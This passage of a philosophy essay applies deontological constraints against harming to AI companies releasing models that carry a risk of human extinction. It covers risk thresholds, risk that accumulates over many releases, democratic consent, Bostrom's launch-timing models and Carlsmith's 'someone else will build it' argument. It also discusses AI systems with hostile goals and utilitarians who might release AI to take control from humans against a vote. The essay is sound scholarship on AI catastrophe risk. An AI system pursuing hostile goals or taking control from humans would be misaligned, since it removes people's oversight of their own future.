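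The constraint must therefore cover harm that an agent does without intending it. The company could be doing such harm even if the AI system killed people by its own decisions, just as a zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage is responsible for the people it kills, although the tiger chooses whom to attack. Quinn suggests that constraints may not cover remote harms that are more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing, which supports the view that the company wouldn't be doing the harm. But the company is closer to the zookeeper than to the motorist whose trip leads to a fatal crash in 2150, because it makes the system, and its staff can describe beforehand how the system might cause a disaster.

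### A danger that falls on everyone at once

Applying a risk threshold to each person separately helped absolutists somewhat because the total danger was divided among several people. Extinction would kill everyone, so the danger cannot be divided this way, and each person's risk equals the probability of extinction.

A 5 percent threshold forbids a release with a 6 percent chance of extinction, whether we look at the total risk or at each person's. A release with a 4 percent chance is below the threshold either way, so sufficiently good results could justify it. The threshold applies to this 4 percent chance of killing everyone just as it does to a 4 percent chance of killing one man on a mountain. The 320 million expected deaths still count, but only as a bad result for the company to weigh against the release's benefits.

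Successive AI releases also endanger the same people each time, which was the hard case for the individualist reply. Häggström points out that if a 2 percent risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for its successor and for rival companies' models too. After a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98^35, or about 49 percent.

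| Chance of extinction per release | Releases until the total passes 5% | Releases until extinction is likelier than survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 35 |
| 1% | 6 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 52 | 693 |
| One in a million | About 51,000 | About 693,000 |

The risks are probably not independent. If all the models shared one flaw that would either prove fatal or not, the total risk could stay close to 2 percent however many companies released them. Safe releases are also some evidence that similar models are safe. But the evidence is weaker for a more capable successor, and Häggström attributes the good record so far mainly to the models' limited abilities.

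Aaronson could avoid this accumulation of risk by treating his 2 percent as a limit on AI development as a whole. If 35 releases shared that limit equally, each could carry a risk of about 0.058 percent, or 1 in 1,700. To calculate its share, a company would need to know how many releases were still to come, including those of its competitors.

Time complicates this further, as it did with McKerlie's repeated non-offenses. After 34 releases without disaster, the chance that the next one kills everyone is still only 2 percent, so a company that considers only future danger could keep releasing models forever. A constraint that covers plans would stop a company that publishes a roadmap of ever stronger models, but not one that decides on each release separately, even though the second company may expose people to the same danger.

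When several companies each impose a risk, it is hard to say whose actions a limit on the total should constrain. If four companies each release one model with a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, everyone alive faces a 7.8 percent risk, but no company has exceeded the 5 percent threshold. As with the cars passing a man's house, a limit on the total would stop the third company only because it released its model later. A government that licenses all four can take responsibility for the total and divide the permitted risk among them. A defender of the threshold therefore has a reason to apply it to governments, since the companies can each stay under it while their combined risk exceeds it.

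### Verdicts at three probabilities

If a moderate constraint weakens in proportion to the risk, the number of releases or companies does not create such puzzles. With an override level of 100, a release with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction must save at least 800,000 lives in expectation, the same threshold as for the laboratory's project. At full force, the constraint would weigh as much as 800 billion lives, or a hundred for each person alive.

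The table applies the main accounts to one release. The assumed risk threshold is 5 percent, the override level is 100 and the cut-off for discounting is 1 in 500,000. Barrington's filter has the same limit as before, under which a person may run at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person.

| Account | 10% | 1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chance of killing forbids | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
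| Filtered Maximization | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Acting only on knowledge | Forbidden | Forbidden if the company knows only the odds | Forbidden if the company knows only the odds |
| Absolute constraint that ignores tiny risks | Forbidden | Forbidden | Risk ignored |
| Risk threshold, total or per person | Forbidden | Permitted if the results are good enough | Permitted if the results are good enough |
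| Constraint scaled by probability | Must save 80 billion lives | Must save 8 billion lives | Must save 800,000 lives |
| Right against normal harms | Depends on how the disaster would happen | Same | Same |
| Ban on intended killing only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Simple consequentialism | Must save 800 million lives | Must save 80 million lives | Must save 8,000 lives |

If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, nearly every account that covers unintended harm either forbids the release or requires a benefit larger than saving everyone alive ten times over. Someone who accepts Hinton's figure and any of these constraints therefore has little need to choose among them. The choice matters at 1 percent and below, where a threshold can permit a release that the scaled constraint forbids in practice.

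Whether the threshold or the scaled constraint is stricter also depends on how many people are at risk. The scaled constraint is lenient about a 1 percent risk to one skier, which it permits if one life is saved. It permits the same risk to everybody alive only if 8 billion lives are saved, because it multiplies by the number of victims and the threshold does not.

The filter is the strictest rule that still permits ordinary life. With this limit, it allows at most a 1 in 80 trillion risk of killing 8 billion people. It may forbid even crossing a street, if doing so has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of starting a chain of events that kills everyone, as Häggström's example from 1914 makes imaginable. To avoid this, a defender of the filter would have to exclude remote effects that an act is equally likely to cause and to prevent.

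The normalcy account gives the same verdict at all three probabilities because, as with the laboratory, the verdict depends on how the disaster would happen. If a company can't check its system's goals, hostile goals may need no special explanation, in which case releasing the system would violate people's rights even if the chance of disaster were one in a million. AI companies and their critics disagree about this, so the account makes the dispute one about engineering rather than probabilities.

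### Consent

The taxi driver asks for consent before he jumps, and consent normally changes what a constraint forbids. A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to the operation, and nobody has a right against a risk she has freely accepted. An AI company could in principle make even a large gamble permissible by getting the consent of the people it puts at risk.

Häggström sees that medical consent doesn't transfer easily to AI risk. If everyone on Earth has a veto, one objector can stop any large project, including most of those that have made people richer. If not everyone has a veto, the rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects, and shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that companies need collective consent through democratic institutions, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue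 that voters understood. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026) he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority's consent doesn't mean that each person has consented. If three of the four people in the taxi vote to jump, the fourth can still object that they had no right to risk her life. If two thirds of humanity agreed to a 2 percent risk of extinction, about 2.7 billion people would not have agreed, many of them children who couldn't. Someone who believes in constraints against harming must think that a vote doesn't cancel these people's claims. A vote can make the decision legitimate, as it does for roads and power stations that kill a few people every year, and it prevents a handful of executives from deciding for everyone. These are good reasons to want a vote, but they don't mean that everyone at risk has accepted the risk.

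Aaronson anticipated the question of who gave companies the right to release AI. He replied that one could equally ask who gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, cars and the internet, and what right anyone would now have to take AI away from people who want it. The comparison with earlier inventions works against anyone who requires consent for every upheaval, but not against someone who requires it only for a substantial risk of killing everyone, since printers had no reason to think they were imposing one. His second question has more force, because a government that bans AI also acts on people without their consent.

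### The same people stand to gain

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction risk from AI a serious subject, argues for accepting large risks to develop superintelligence. He says developing it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligent AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

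His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch goes well, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk up to about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to one third.

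Bostrom's calculation gives no extra weight to killing. To add that weight, one can count 40 years of life as one life, so that success is worth 34 lives to each person, and multiply the possible deaths by an override level W. The launch is then justified if the risk is at most 34/(34 + W).

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Highest acceptable risk, no constraint | Override level of 10 | Override level of 100 |
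|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 77% | 25% |
| 60 years | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

Even a fairly strong constraint would thus permit a 25 percent risk of extinction if very long lives counted in full. A defender of constraints could reject this way of counting, since she might think that lengthening someone's life by 1,360 years is not like saving 34 people, just as many small benefits don't add up to a reason to let someone die. Her position would then be closer to the second row, or below it.

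Bostrom accounts for people valuing extra years less the more they already have. Few, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He models this caution with a figure from health economics, which lowers the highest acceptable risk in his simplest model only from 97 to about 93 percent. Häggström replies that ordinary people would think a person mad for offering such a deal at a 20 percent risk, or even 1 percent. To refuse a 2 percent risk on selfish grounds alone, someone would have to value the additional 1,360 years at less than about a fiftieth of her remaining 40. Some people may value them that little, but others would refuse because they care about their children and about humanity continuing after them, which Bostrom's model leaves out.

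The surgery comparison raises the issue of consent again. An operation that serves the patient's interests is still an assault if she has refused it, or if the surgeon could have asked her and didn't. Surgeons may presume consent only when a patient is unconscious and can't wait. People can express their views on AI, so their consent can't be presumed. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and he regards giving people radical life extension at a 95 percent risk of extinction as a form of paternalism he could not support.

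People would also gain unequally from a launch. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people should want an earlier launch than young, healthy and comfortable people. Suppose success adds 20 years to everyone's life. A launch is then in the interests of a woman with one year left at any extinction risk below about 95 percent, but in the interests of a child with 80 years left only if the risk is below 20 percent. At a 50 percent risk, anyone who launches for the woman's sake gambles with the child's life against the child's interests, which is the kind of act that constraints forbid.

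The choice between launching now and never launching is also artificial. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best policy is often to wait, though usually for no more than a few years. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have a capable system, pause for months or a few years to study it directly and make it safe, and then launch.

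The constraint against harming lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths, or 0.8 percent of everyone alive, if the launch would have saved them all. Someone who counts every death equally should wait a year whenever that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. But the company would cause the deaths from extinction and only allow the deaths from disease. With an override level of 100, it should wait whenever a year lowers the risk by more than about 0.008 points, or 1 in 13,000. Both thresholds overstate the harm of waiting, since most people who die of disease are old and lose fewer years than the average person would in an extinction.

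Someone could object that a government that forbids the AI launch might harm the dying, not just allow them to die. If a guard locks a pharmacy while a sick man is on his way to buy medicine, the guard seems to harm him. The comparison holds if the medicine is safe for everyone else, but if selling it might poison the town, the guard would be right to lock the pharmacy. The objection also doesn't apply to a company that chooses to delay its own launch, since that doesn't stop anyone else from launching.

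Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and hardware might keep improving, making progress more sudden and dangerous when the pause ends. He doesn't present his models as policy advice. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that judging the best date would require considering other important factors. In the discussion of the paper, what appears to be his reply to a reader says he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. Readers may miss these qualifications. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* (2026) "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

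### Averting other disasters

AI might also prevent other catastrophes, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. Aaronson thinks the chance of some existential catastrophe in the coming century is far above 2 percent. He thinks the AI race is about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, or more likely, and on balance he favours going ahead with extreme caution. Stopping a dangerous technology can also do great damage, and he compares opponents of AI to the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who fought nuclear power and so, in his view, increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels.

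*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Suppose, as an example of how such models work, that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. Waiting another year then reduces the total risk only if that year's research lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

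Unlike a constraint, these calculations treat a disaster that the developers cause as no worse than one they fail to prevent. With an override level of 100, a 2 percent risk of causing extinction would be justified only by a 200 percent chance of preventing it, which is impossible. Even certain prevention could justify no more than a 1 percent risk. With an override level of 10, justifying the 2 percent risk would take at least a 20 percent chance of saving humanity. Aaronson's estimates favour going ahead only if causing a death is barely worse than allowing one.

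On Unruh's view, the constraint against harming loses its extra weight if AI prevents as much danger as it creates, because nobody's overall risk rises. The example of the town's ambulance counts against this argument, but there the town sacrifices some people for others, whereas in an extinction everyone dies, so nobody survives at the expense of the dead. The argument is therefore stronger for extinction risks than for ambulances, provided that the developers' estimate of the disasters prevented is at least as well founded as their estimate of the danger. That condition may be hard to meet, because engineers can study a system they have built, but nobody can test whether a future system would stop a war.

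### Others would build it anyway

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the principles that govern its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk, at least at the present level of understanding. He argues that even someone who cared only about people alive today would probably do better to delay superintelligence by a few years. In his view, the only viable justification for building it now is that somebody else otherwise will.

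This replacement argument supports a company only if its launch prevents a more dangerous one. Suppose a careless company is about to launch a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a more careful company could launch one with an 8 percent chance. If the careful company's launch would stop the other, the total risk falls to 8 percent, and 160 million fewer people die in expectation. If both launch, the total rises to 17.2 percent. Competition often makes rivals move faster instead of stopping them. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's existence has drawbacks of this kind, but thinks it is probably good on balance.

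Even in the first case, the constraint counts against launching, because it applies to risking everyone's life even when doing so would stop someone else from risking it more. With an override level of 100, the careful company may launch only if its own system has at most a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, a hundredth of the risk from the system it replaces.

That seems too strict when the people put at risk are the same people who benefit. If a man pushes you out of the way of a truck and breaks your arm, he harms you to spare you something worse, and you have no complaint. Likewise, it is hard to see how anyone could object to a company lowering her risk of death from 10 to 8 percent. A constraint based on what potential victims can object to would permit the launch, as would Unruh's view.

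But the same reasoning justifies too much when the rival's system is equally dangerous, since it would also excuse the arms trader who sold to a dictator with another supplier. A company that defends itself by saying it replaces a rival therefore has to show that it makes people safer, not just that it makes no difference.

Each company can also point to the others as a reason to continue. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" as one explanation of the race, but adds that an explanation is not an excuse. He compares the companies to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by betraying the other although both would be better off cooperating. Carlsmith concludes that if every company sincerely wanted to stop and continued only because of the others, all of them should welcome an enforceable agreement to stop together. He supports coordinated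 restraint until people understand much better how to build superintelligence safely. In the meantime, he doesn't think Anthropic must stop alone, because some competitors have made clear that they would keep racing anyway, but he thinks there may come a time when it should.

Carlsmith's own decision raises the narrower question of whether someone may work for a company that is acting wrongly. He thinks some safety researchers may, even at companies that do more harm than good, and says he relies on a fairly strong intuition about people he knows. One reason to accept his view is that a researcher who cuts a company's risk of causing extinction from 10 to 9.99 percent saves 800,000 lives in expectation and doesn't launch anything herself. The case is weaker for a researcher whose work also brings the launch forward. One reader objected that Carlsmith could have worked for an international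 treaty instead. That objection is about where he could do the most good, which constraints don't settle.

### Utilitarians at AI companies

If the constraint is a safeguard against people who would gamble with everyone's lives for a greater good, it matters whether such people are building AI. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, claims that they are. It argues that many influential employees of the leading companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total well-being of all sentient beings. If AI systems become sentient, they might feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources and exist in far larger numbers. A total utilitarian would then have reason to give them nearly all resources. The essay cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that considers a compromise that gives such beings 99.99 percent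 of resources and humans 0.01 percent.

The essay concedes that perhaps none of these employees would endorse human extinction. Its concern is a choice in which protecting humanity means giving up an enormous amount of well-being. For example, the public might vote to keep humans in control, and a utilitarian who trusted the AI systems' values more might be tempted to release them anyway, accepting some chance of extinction. The essay also cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. That estimate is one person's guess, and the employees the essay names have connections to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who reject total utilitarianism.

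A consequentialist can answer that her theory usually calls for more caution than a constraint does. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a century's delay uses up one ten-millionth of it, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.00001 percentage points. Bostrom recognises that very long delays can be best from this impersonal point of view, but his models support shorter delays because they count only people alive today. Häggström, using Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future people on Earth, calculates that a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. He does not rely on this figure because he thinks the threat to people alive today is reason enough.

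The consequentialist can also point out that nobody knows whether AI systems are or will be sentient. Extinction can't be undone if they turn out not to be, but a civilisation that waits can still create happy machines later. A person who overrides a democratic vote because of her own moral calculations is probably wrong about something, so a sensible consequentialist would distrust herself in that position.

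These answers show that utilitarianism rarely favours the gamble, but humanity's protection still depends on the calculation. If a utilitarian became confident that machines would be happier than people and that humans stood in their way, the theory would give her a reason to let humans die out. The essay proposes an alternative, Eigenism, on which each person's concern for others should match how closely connected they are. Eigenism would favour humans over machines, but it does not limit risk. A devoted son with a dying mother could conclude that he should launch the AI at once, whatever the danger to strangers.

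A constraint against harming would stop both a utilitarian who releases an AI system so that it will take control from humans and a company that releases one to cure diseases. But the utilitarian intends people to lose control of their future, as a means to her goal. If that loss is a harm, even the narrow constraint against intended harm forbids her act, however unlikely it is that anyone dies.
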